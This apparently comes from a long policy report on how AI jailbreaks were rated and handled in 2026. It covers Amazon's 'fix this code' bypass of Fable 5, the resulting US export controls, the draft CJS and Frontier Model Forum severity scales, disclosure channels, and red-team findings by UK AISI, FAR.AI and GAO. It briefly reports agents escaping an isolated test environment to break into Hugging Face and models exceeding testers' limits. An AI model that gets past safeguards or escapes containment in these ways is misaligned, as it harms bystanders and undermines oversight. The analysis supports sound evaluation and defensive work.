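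Project Glasswing had produced thousands of flaw reports that could have supported a better test. Maintainers had not yet patched most of the flaws. Testers could have picked a few that Mythos had found and weaker models had missed, given Fable 5 the code without pointing out the flaws, and asked it to fix whatever was wrong. If it repaired them, a user could compare the old and new code to locate flaws that otherwise only Mythos could find. Amazon used known and planted flaws, so no result from its test could have shown whether Fable 5 could make such repairs. Anthropic wrote that the technique had exposed no skills unique to Mythos, but its post does not describe trying the same request on harder code.

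Bayes' rule also doesn't account for the harm that waiting could do. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that leaving a dangerous bypass open for a weekend would do 20 times as much harm as switching the model off. Pausing then does less expected harm than waiting whenever the probability exceeds 5%, and 10.5% is well above that. So an official could accept that the Amazon report proved very little and still reasonably ask for a pause while someone ran the better test.

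But 10% was also above the threshold, so on those numbers the official had just as good a reason to stop the release on 9 June, when, by Anthropic's account, the government raised no objection. The calculation also changes over time, because defenders lose more with each day they go without the models, while a few days of testing should make the danger much clearer. A weekend's pause of Fable 5 was considerably easier to justify than an open-ended order that also took Mythos 5 away from the people using it to repair software.

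### The talks and the return of both models

Anthropic's delegation to Washington included Nicholas Carlini, who in March had urged his colleagues not to release Mythos yet. He now had to explain why releasing Fable 5 was safer than holding it back. The two sides spent hours in meetings and calls. According to Hindustan Times, some officials wanted any settlement to include an acknowledgement that Anthropic could have handled the release and its communication with the White House better.

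It was unclear what else would satisfy them. On 15 June Willison quoted Axios on two possible ways out. Anthropic could make its models impossible to jailbreak, which Axios acknowledged might not be achievable. Alternatively, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the matter might come down to "an attitude fix". NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, had announced Vassilev's proof against perfect guardrails three days before Lutnick signed the order. If Commerce officials wanted a model that nobody could jailbreak, they were asking for something that a scientist in their own department had just argued could not exist.

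The first round of talks ended on 16 June without agreement. Two days later, according to Herrera and Nolan, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and develop a joint framework for judging when a future jailbreak was dangerous. The framework came closer to addressing the underlying problem, since officials and Anthropic had been arguing about severity with no agreed way to measure it.

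Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, for an approved set of US organisations. Releasing it first makes more sense if officials cared a great deal about who was using the models, and not only about the jailbreak, because Mythos 5 was the model without cyber safeguards. The list of approved organisations directly controlled who could use it. Fable 5 came back only after Anthropic had trained a new classifier against Amazon's technique.

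The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, almost three weeks after Anthropic switched it off. Anthropic had promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* credits both the tighter safeguards and the offer of early access with ending the dispute. Because the two came together, outsiders can't tell which one persuaded officials, or whether the replication on weaker models did.

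Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the executive order of 2 June had stressed voluntary cooperation. In the statement CyberScoop quotes, he did not say whether the original finding was serious. Even after the restrictions were lifted, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5. A person familiar with the dispute had told Axios in June that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce.

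Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who generally favours closer scrutiny of AI, had objected to the government's approach in the first days of the dispute. He accepted that restricting exports of a frontier model might sometimes be justified, but told CyberScoop that such decisions needed a transparent process with clear rules, and that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised doubts about the administration's motives. He called on Congress to create a statutory framework for testing and approving frontier models. Anthropic had asked for something similar on the night of the order, when it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law and grounded in technical facts.

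## July to November 2026: scales for rating a jailbreak

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials on 12 June that the Amazon bypass was narrow. "Narrow" describes how many tasks a jailbreak makes possible, not how dangerous they are. A narrow jailbreak would be very serious if it produced a working attack on an unknown flaw in Linux, while one that worked on many tasks but gave only what a search engine returns would hardly matter. Security teams have long had a common severity score for software flaws, but developers and governments had no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks when the Commerce Department issued its order.

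### How people score software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a security flaw from 0 to 10. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether they need an account, and how badly they could damage the system's secrecy, accuracy and availability. A published formula turns the answers into a score. In version 3.1, a flaw that lets a stranger take complete control of a print server over the network scores 9.8. If the stranger can only crash it, the score is 7.5. If taking control requires physical access to the machine, the score is 6.8. Scores are grouped into ranges named "none", "low", "medium", "high" and "critical".

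Scorers disagree, but a bank can still tell from a score of 9.8 that the print server needs urgent repair, even if it has never heard of the server's maker.

These questions don't fit jailbreaks well. Nearly anyone can reach a public chatbot over the network, and a jailbreak usually damages nothing by itself. The harm depends on what the chatbot's answer lets someone do elsewhere.

A few people had tried to score jailbreaks before June. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, grades them from 0 to 10. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, describes modules for subjects such as illicit drugs and chemical threats, which measure on a scale of 0 to 100 how much prohibited content a model produced. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines that measure with three others:

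score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.30 × R + 0.30 × F)

V is the share of vendors whose models are vulnerable, M the share of models, R the share of subjects to which the method can be adapted, and F the average completeness of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a method scores 6.95 by working on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, and drawing answers that are 80% complete.

This formula would give a score of 10 to a method that drew a complete but long-published drug recipe from every model and worked as well on every other subject. It would give 3.65 to a method that drew an entirely new attack from one model in ten, belonging to one vendor in five, and worked on nothing else. That ranking may suit a bounty operator deciding how many companies to warn, but it would not have helped in the June dispute, which was about what an attacker gained.

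The *Publications* page of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, lists a brief on incident reporting from 12 May 2026, but none on grading a jailbreak.

### Anthropic's draft scale

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in the same post as its four categories of request. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS, and names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners helping to draft it. One of these partners had produced the report that led to the order.

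The scale has four axes. The first, capability gain, is how far a single successful jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. Those might include scanners, public collections of exploits, and fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it crashes. The top score, 4, is for output that would have severe consequences if misused and that either matches a human expert's or greatly speeds up an expert's work. Help useful only to novices scores lower, and so does unreliable output. If a jailbroken model lists 50 suspected flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the three.

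A score of zero for capability gain ends the process. The finding is then CJS-0, however simple or widely known the technique may be.

The second axis, breadth, is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero on this axis. Breadth matters partly because a real attack usually takes several steps, and a jailbreak that covers only the first leaves the attacker to manage the others.

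The third criterion, ease of weaponization, is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn knowledge of the technique into a working attack. Skill here means skill with language models, since Anthropic covers hacking expertise under capability gain. Suppose a specialist needs a week to get a technique working, but the model then writes better exploits than most professionals could. That technique scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. A plain request that gets beginner-level help scores low on gain and high on ease.

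The last axis is discoverability, which has three levels in SecurityBrief UK's summary: the technique is already public, a testing team could find it with standard effort, or finding it takes specialist work and the finder reports it confidentially. A technique so obvious that it might as well be public also gets the highest score. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity, which is a reason to report it privately first.

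The scorer adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level:

| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or informational |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant four, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1, and a mistake of even one level would misjudge the seriousness by a factor of four.

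A reviewer may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced a single output that is alarming in itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique rarely works. The developer may be unable to fix the jailbreak soon. Or the jailbreak may be much more dangerous when combined with others that have not yet been fixed.

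The one-way rule stops a developer from using its discretion to downplay an embarrassing result. It presumably doesn't stop anyone from correcting an axis score based on a factual mistake. Otherwise a cautious early guess would stand permanently, even if better tests showed it was wrong.

### Log4Shell at different dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free component that a huge number of Java programs used for logging. An attacker who got a vulnerable program to log a certain kind of text could make it fetch and run the attacker's code. The flaw scored 10 on CVSS, the maximum.

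In the example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell. Two of the three versions are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw then, so the jailbreak gets a higher severity rating than in the third. The third version uses a present-day model. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0. The model behaves essentially the same way each time, but the attacker's alternatives have changed.

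Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10 because it describes the flaw, and an unpatched server is still open to the same attack. CVSS has optional adjustments for changing circumstances, but people usually quote the base score. A CJS level, by contrast, describes the difference between a jailbroken model and everything else an attacker could use on a particular date, so it means little without that date.

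The level can also fall much faster than comparing 2021 with the present suggests. Log4Shell became public around 10 December 2021, and scanners could detect it within days, so a jailbreak that only found the flaw could have dropped to CJS-0 before the end of the month. But attackers were searching the internet for vulnerable servers in those same weeks, and a model that wrote working exploits for particular unpatched products might still have helped them considerably. Before choosing what to compare the jailbreak with, a scorer therefore has to decide whether its task was finding the flaw or exploiting it.

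### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In early November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes two categories, severity and likelihood, and four components, each scored from 0 to 3. According to Kumari, the components cover what new or restricted capability the jailbreak unlocks (capability gain), how broad or powerful that capability is (capability scope), how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice (ease of deployment), and how easily others can find and reproduce it (ease of discovery).

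The components are close to Anthropic's four axes under slightly different names, but the larger change is how they combine. Anthropic's draft scale adds capability gain to the other scores once it is above zero, so high scores elsewhere can raise the rating of a jailbreak that offers attackers very little. In the Forum's framework, according to Ferreira, capability gain sets a minimum and a maximum rating, and the other components can move the rating only within that range.

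The ceiling keeps a trivial jailbreak from scoring high just because it is easy and widely known. The floor applies when a technique gives attackers a great deal but only a few specialists know it. Its obscurity is a poor reason to rate it low, because someone could leak it overnight.

The word "restricted" in Kumari's wording could cause problems if read literally. Any task that a developer had chosen to block would then count as a gain, even if other companies' models perform it for anyone who asks. Ferreira reports that the Forum, like Anthropic, uses a moving baseline, which makes this reading unlikely. The choice of reading still matters for the Amazon finding, because Fable 5's security review was certainly restricted but probably not new.

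| | Anthropic's draft CJS scale | Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| What the jailbreak gives an attacker | Capability gain, breadth | Capability gain, capability scope |
| How easily it can cause harm | Ease of weaponization, discoverability | Ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Points for capability gain | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3, as for every component |
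| Role of capability gain | Zero ends the scoring; above zero, it is added to the others | Sets a floor and a ceiling for the rating |
| Comments | Invited, with no closing date | Invited until 21 December 2026 |
| Status | Early draft | Initial release, which the Forum advises against relying on yet |

The Forum planned to test the framework on different jailbreaks before refining it, and its advice to wait seems right. Two testing teams could accept the four components and still give the same jailbreak different scores, and nobody will know how often that happens until several teams have rated the same cases separately.

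### Scoring the Amazon finding

The scores here are illustrative, not official. They apply to the finding as it stood in mid-June, when the request to "fix this code" had already appeared in the press.

Three of the four components are fairly easy to rate. The technique worked on several flaws, in both existing and new code, but for essentially one kind of task, so its breadth is low but above zero. It is easy to use because anyone can type the request, though the researchers took several manual steps to get test scripts and would have needed many more to carry out an attack. It gets the top score for discoverability, and probably would have even before the press coverage, since programmers make the same request every day.

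Capability gain is the hardest to score. Anthropic's replication found that weaker models could do the same work, which puts the gain at 0. Someone who distrusts the replication might score the gain as 1, reasoning that Fable 5 found the flaws a little more reliably or with fewer false alarms.

| | CJS scale | Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth or scope | Low | 1 |
| Ease of use | Medium | 2 |
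| Discoverability | Full marks | 3 |
| Result if capability gain is 0 | CJS-0 | Presumably the lowest rating |
| Result if capability gain is 1 | At least CJS-1, and possibly higher | Probably still low, because of the ceiling |

On the CJS scale, the first point of capability gain adds far more to the score than the second. Suppose the other three axes add up to six points. If the capability gain is 0, those six points don't count and the finding is informational. A gain of 1 brings the total to seven, and a gain of 2 brings it to eight. The scale is therefore most sensitive where the evidence is hardest to interpret, between a model that gives attackers no help and one that gives them slight help.

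The Forum's ceiling makes this jump smaller. For a finding like Amazon's, which is easy to use and discover but offers an attacker little, this works better than adding the scores together.

The exploit demonstration could count as a separate finding. It involved one vulnerability, so it would score zero for breadth on the CJS scale. Every model in Anthropic's replication managed it, so the case for zero capability gain is stronger for the exploit than for finding the flaws.

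A reviewer might have argued for a higher level on the grounds that Anthropic could not fix the bypass soon, but the new classifier would have disproved that within weeks.

The CJS scale rates a technique, but the replication covered only the examples in Amazon's report. A capability gain of zero therefore also assumes that the technique would add nothing on harder code, and nobody has published a test of that. If the assumption is wrong, the capability gain might be 3 or 4, and the finding would rank near the top of both scales.

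Still, either scale would have greatly narrowed the June argument. Officials and Anthropic could probably have agreed on three components within an hour, then spent the rest of Friday giving Amazon's files, and some harder ones, to half a dozen other models. It is much less clear that this would have satisfied officials who were also worried about who had access to Mythos.

### Who chooses the baseline

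Because capability gain matters so much, the rating depends largely on which tools are chosen for comparison. Anthropic's draft refers to publicly deployed tools and widely available models. That excludes Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations had, but it is unclear how to treat a model that does the work only after someone jailbreaks it too. It is also unclear whose tools count. A jailbreak that adds nothing to the abilities of an intelligence agency with private exploits and expert staff could greatly increase those of a small criminal gang.

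Reliability also complicates the rating. Suppose Fable 5 finds a flaw every time and a free model finds it on average once in 50 attempts. Someone who runs the free model 50 times has about a 64% chance of finding the flaw at least once. Fable 5 then offers only convenience if the free model is cheap to run and a test script can confirm the flaw automatically, but it saves days of skilled work if an expert has to check each of the 50 answers by hand.

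The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* had already called the choice of baseline an open question in June 2025, one that might benefit from common practices across the industry.

People can argue productively about a baseline if they can see it, so a rating could include the date, the models and tools tried, the number of attempts, and the kind of attacker the scorer had in mind. Anthropic's June replication left out several of these details, so an outsider couldn't repeat it or say exactly what was wrong with it.

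### Developers as judges of their own models

Anthropic wrote the first scale, builds the model and grades the findings that outsiders submit. It published the draft shortly after losing almost three weeks of Fable 5's sales over a jailbreak that scores zero on that scale, based on Anthropic's own replication. This doesn't make the scale wrong, but an official would be right to notice it.

Moving the work to the Forum helps only a little. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), described it to a House subcommittee as an industry-supported nonprofit with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six would prefer low ratings for their own models, although as competitors each has some reason to challenge another's low rating. xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, is not a member, and neither is the Chinese developer of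 Kimi.

Software vendors have the same conflict of interest, since they often score their own flaws under CVSS. NIST's National Vulnerability Database has often published a second score next to the vendor's, so users can see when the two differ. CAISI and UK AISI could publish second scores for jailbreaks, as they already test models with the developers' cooperation.

Independent testing also supplies part of the evidence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives FAR.AI's estimates of what a jailbreak costs, which help in scoring discoverability. The estimates do not show whether a jailbroken model's answers went beyond what other tools would have given, which is the judgement developers have most reason to slant in their own favour.

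An outside scorer needs the exact technique to rate a jailbreak, but publishing it would make the jailbreak more dangerous. So the public will often get a number without the evidence for it, as happened with the unpublished Amazon paper. Publishing the score for each component and the list of tools used for comparison would at least show where two scorers disagreed.

### A baseline that keeps rising

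If severity is measured against other models, a jailbreak's rating falls whenever a competitor releases a better model. A CJS-3 jailbreak that a developer left unfixed could drop to CJS-0 within a year.

This reasoning is partly correct. Closing a jailbreak in Fable 5 does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere for free, and the fix may well block legitimate work. But the reasoning fails when every developer uses it. Suppose five companies release equally capable models, each with a jailbreak that gives access to expert hacking skills. Each company can point to the other four and claim that its own jailbreak adds nothing. All five jailbreaks then score zero, even though attackers have a dangerous tool that they lacked the year before.

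One remedy is to exclude other companies' jailbroken models from the baseline and count only what anyone can get without a bypass. None of the five companies could then excuse a jailbreak of its own model by citing jailbreaks of the others' models. All of their jailbreaks would keep a high rating until someone released an equally capable model, either without safeguards or with safeguards that people could remove after downloading it. If the specialists who protested in June were right about Chinese open-weight models, that may take only months, and a rating of zero would then be accurate because a jailbreak would add nothing.

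Jailbreak ratings would be a poor measure of the world's security, however. They could fall because safeguards had improved, or only because attackers could get the same help without a jailbreak. A government that wants to know whether hacking is getting easier overall should look at capability tests and actual attacks.

### No rule for when a government should act

Anthropic hoped that a common scale would let developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. Its draft does not specify what anyone should do at each level. Officials who accepted a rating could still order a model offline over a CJS-1 finding or leave a CJS-4 finding to the developer.

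CVSS has the same limitation, and security teams have built other tools to supplement it. Resilient Cyber's discussion also covers two of these, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. SSVC is a decision tree in which an organisation answers questions, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw and how much damage they could do, to reach a decision such as "track" or "act".

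Under a similar decision tree for jailbreaks, developers might handle a CJS-0 or CJS-1 finding as an ordinary repair, while officials could demand a pause of a few days for a CJS-4 so that CAISI could check the score. The tree would also have to account for evidence that attackers were already using the jailbreak and for how many defenders would lose access to the model, neither of which is among the four components of either scale. Agreeing on such a tree would be harder than agreeing on a score, because it would commit a government in advance to leaving some jailbroken models on the market.

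## July to December 2026: where findings are sent and how later ones were handled

The tester in the print-server example has two findings to report, a missing length check and a rewording that bypassed the model's safeguards. By mid-July 2026 the United States had a federal clearinghouse for flaws like the missing check. A bypass still went to the model's developer, unless the finder could reach a senior official by phone, as Amazon's chief executive had in June.

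### Telling the developer

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. It also promised that a team would watch its main channels for such reports around the clock. If attackers were already using a jailbreak to devastate power grids or banks, the company would start adding preliminary defences as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It set no deadlines for less severe findings.

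Anthropic's staff judge the submissions. Tricks that reveal the model's standing instructions are out of scope, and Anthropic publishes those instructions. In its two posts about the programme, the company doesn't mention payment, explain when a finder may publish, or promise not to sue the finder or close their account. If its older disclosure policy applies, a finder must warn Anthropic before telling anyone else, including a government agency.

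OpenAI relied heavily on testers it already knew. For its GPT-5.6 models, four private firms had access from 3 June and tested for more than a month. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they could read the reasoning of the system that checks the model's answers and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI first checked whether a method worked on several forbidden requests, then whether it still worked over long hacking tasks. OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything these firms found.

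OpenAI also reproduces, blocks and retests jailbreaks that people report later. But a researcher working without an arrangement can look like an attacker. Repeated attempts to chain exploits can lead OpenAI to restrict, suspend or ban an account.

### Working with government testers

UK AISI mostly finds its own jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads this work, describes two years of finding attacks on most of the leading developers' models, reporting them and helping with repairs. The agency and the developer both assess the result, and the public may hear of it when the developer publishes. The testers have little reason to worry about being sued or losing their accounts, because the developer invited them.

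CAISI has a similar arrangement with Anthropic and OpenAI. It is less clear how either agency would handle a jailbreak sent in by a stranger. The executive order of 2 June did not name an office to receive such reports.

### The federal clearinghouse

The White House launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the executive order's deadline. It was already receiving reports, according to the White House (2026). Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury and supported by the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). According to SC Media, it coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to make them, and the administration had not said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

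The tasks that the law firm Steptoe lists for Gold Eagle all concern software flaws, as in the executive order, and the launch announcement does not mention model safeguards. Gold Eagle would therefore cover the print server's missing length check, but apparently not the wording that got past the model's refusal. It is organised around distributing patches, though a model is arguably software too.

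Amazon's June report would have given Gold Eagle little to do, because the flaws it described were either already in the CVE catalogue or planted by the researchers. If a jailbroken model found new flaws, researchers would need to file two reports, one to the clearinghouse about the software and one to the model's developer about the jailbreak.

GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that Gold Eagle's success depends on whether companies trust the clearinghouse enough to share what they find. Some may hesitate because the director of the National Security Agency is a member, and a company that hands over an unpatched flaw would want to know who can see it before the patch is ready.

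### Going public

A finder can also post the result publicly. Pliny the Liberator, the hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 in June, posted screenshots on X along with what were supposedly the model's standing instructions. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Screenshots alone can't establish whether the claimed jailbreak met that standard.

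Publishing a finding puts pressure on the developer to fix the problem, though the fix may be shallow. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts that circulate online, so they wrote new ones based on the same ideas, and many of these worked.

### Anthropic's promises and the halt in testing

In June, Anthropic promised to notify officials of "significant" jailbreaks and of patterns of misuse. It agreed to let them test the safeguards it builds in response, show them its reports on attackers before publication, and take part in the clearinghouse. The promised early access applies to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and Anthropic's technical staff would work with the government's testers.

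According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity.

Anthropic did not define "significant", and its promise to notify officials is not tied to any level of its draft severity scale. It also did not promise to publish the notices, so outsiders have little way to check whether it sends them. CAISI's test of the new Fable 5 classifier is a visible example of the cooperation, but it came before Anthropic announced these commitments.

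Three weeks later, on 23 July, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models. During a test that month, OpenAI agents had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later resumed the evaluations. It is unclear whether the halt affected the government testers to whom it had just promised more access.

Halting tests can keep them from harming bystanders, but it also delays evidence that officials need. If nobody can test a model's hacking skills with the safeguards off, it is hard to judge what a new bypass might expose.

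On 3 August UK AISI told OpenAI about a cyber evaluation on simulated networks, begun on 25 July, in which models had exceeded the testers' limits. OpenAI writes that two of the 19 events involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. After the Hugging Face breach, Moussouris argued that developers and government evaluators must be able to contain their models and warn anyone affected, ideally before any harm occurs. Ordinary coordinated disclosure does not quite cover this, because the tester may have caused the damage it has to report.

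### UK AISI and GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners. *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the company limited the preview at the US government's request. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July and disclosed in its system card, published the same day, that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of its testing so far.

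Some of these jailbreaks got the model to carry out long tasks by itself, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The testers often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, but they could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of its safety monitor and the classifiers' verdicts on each attempt. A criminal would have none of this information and would probably need longer.

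The jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI observed the same thing with the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search. With nothing blocking its answers, Sol succeeded on 83.6% of tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after further repairs. These figures are for OpenAI's own jailbreak and don't show how well the repairs worked against UK AISI's.

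In one UK AISI simulation, Sol completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The agency judged that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it had a way in. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity capability "high", one level below "critical".

OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but the agency expected, with reason, that further testing would find similar ones. The Decoder reports that the agency had earlier built a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the agency from checking the final version.

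*U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6* (Kahn, 2026) compares the British finding with Amazon's. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, told Kahn that patching closed the specific attacks but not the whole category. Judging by the published descriptions, the British finding was more serious because it unlocked long offensive tasks on a capable model, while much weaker models could match what Amazon's technique produced. However, Amazon's finding was far easier to reproduce.

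The release went ahead, and neither government publicly restricted the model over the finding. The US government had already delayed the release by about two weeks, reportedly because of cybersecurity concerns like those behind the Fable 5 order. This was before OpenAI published the British results, and it is not known whether US officials had already seen them.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In the week of 13 July, GPT-5.6 Sol passed another test, in which FAR.AI tried 1,500 jailbreaks on each of four models. The harmful requests were about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. FAR.AI had assembled 1,000 of the jailbreaks at random from 67 building blocks, most of which came from public sources, and experts had put together the other 500.

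| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

A jailbreak counted as universal if it met FAR.AI's threshold in at least one subject. The random search produced the low prices for breaking Grok and Gemini, both under $300. Breaking Grok for cyberattacks alone cost $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Expert guidance raised the share of jailbreaks that worked on Grok from about 6% to 77%, so a skilled attacker would probably need to spend less than these prices.

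FAR.AI's zeros for Sol are compatible with UK AISI's success. Finding nothing in 1,000 random attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. FAR.AI's building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 of those could still be universal jailbreaks for Sol. FAR.AI also left out methods that adjust an attack according to how the model responds, whereas UK AISI could adjust its attacks and see why each attempt had failed.

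Timm and colleagues published shortened examples and gave the full transcripts privately to the affected companies. They argue that developers could fix these weaknesses with defences that competitors already use. An earlier test of Grok suggests that partial repairs are possible. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, although the newer model did no better in the other four subjects.

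FAR.AI suggested that governments could require its minimum standard when they buy AI models. No government publicly restricted Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro because of the results. The test did not measure capability gain, so it is better evidence about the safeguards than about the danger the models pose.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, gave the developers no warning. In spring 2026 its staff posed as ordinary users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms applied safeguards, such as refusing requests or removing text, but each gave usable information within 12 hours.

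GAO finished its report in October and released it on 18 November, without the prompts or the names of the platforms behind each result. Kevin Walsh, who directed the work, told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish it at all (Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*).

GAO called the resulting plans "largely viable" after consulting experts, who said the suggested explosives would detonate. But the investigators had assembled the plans partly from outside sources and their own experience. Some answers also contained mistakes, such as inaccurate maps and an event that was not taking place on the date given.

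Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an internet search. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Much the same question had arisen with the Amazon report. GAO could have answered it by giving the same task to a second team with only a search engine and comparing the plans. Without that comparison, the test shows that safeguards failed on all four platforms but not how much the failures would have helped an attacker.

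The developers heard about the findings before the public did. Their letters responding to GAO, some dated October, appeared with the report. Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results (Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and said the model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. GAO did not independently check this.

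The investigators had used the versions available to consumers that spring, including Claude 4 and Gemini 3 Flash (Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*). Restricting those versions in November would probably have achieved little. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the report and was about to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, instead promised an early hearing and called for legislation.

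### Why June ended differently

| Finding | When the developer learned of it | Known US government action |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon on Fable 5, June | Probably by 12 June, possibly after officials | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.6 Sol, July | During testing before the wider release | None after publication; release already staggered |
| FAR.AI on four models, July | Received transcripts privately | None |
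| GAO on four platforms, November | After the tests but before publication | Senate hearing planned |

A month after the June order, the US government let OpenAI release a model for which British testers had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks, and the testers expected more to be found. Officials evidently had no rule that a powerful model must be taken off the market if its cyber safeguards are bypassed. This weakens the case that the Amazon technique alone justified the June order.

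It is much weaker evidence that officials singled out Anthropic. OpenAI had agreed to a staggered release and worked on the reported jailbreaks before selling the model widely. Fable 5 was already on sale when officials heard about its bypass, and by their account Anthropic refused to withdraw it. Officials also believed that Mythos was more capable than its rivals, so they had reason to worry more about a failure in Fable's safeguards than in Grok's or Gemini's. GAO can advise Congress on its findings but cannot impose export controls.

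The June dispute may have changed how officials behaved, since their order had shut Fable 5 down for everyone. A fairer comparison would need another developer that was already selling an equally capable model, faced a similar bypass, and refused to withdraw the model, and none of the later cases is close to that.

How the findings reached the developers probably mattered too. UK AISI gave OpenAI reproducible jailbreaks over several rounds of testing, before its model was widely available. In June, Anthropic's model was already on sale, and Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass.

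## July to December 2026: what tighter safeguards cost defenders

To address the Amazon finding, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 before the model's return on 1 July. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic expects any answer that gets through to be too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many more.

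A programmer who asks for a fix to a crashing print server writes almost the same request as Amazon's researchers did, so a classifier that reliably blocks the researchers' requests will also block some of the programmer's. Opus 4.8 then answers instead. It would probably fix a missing length check just as well, but the programmer loses more when the code is difficult.

### Choosing a threshold

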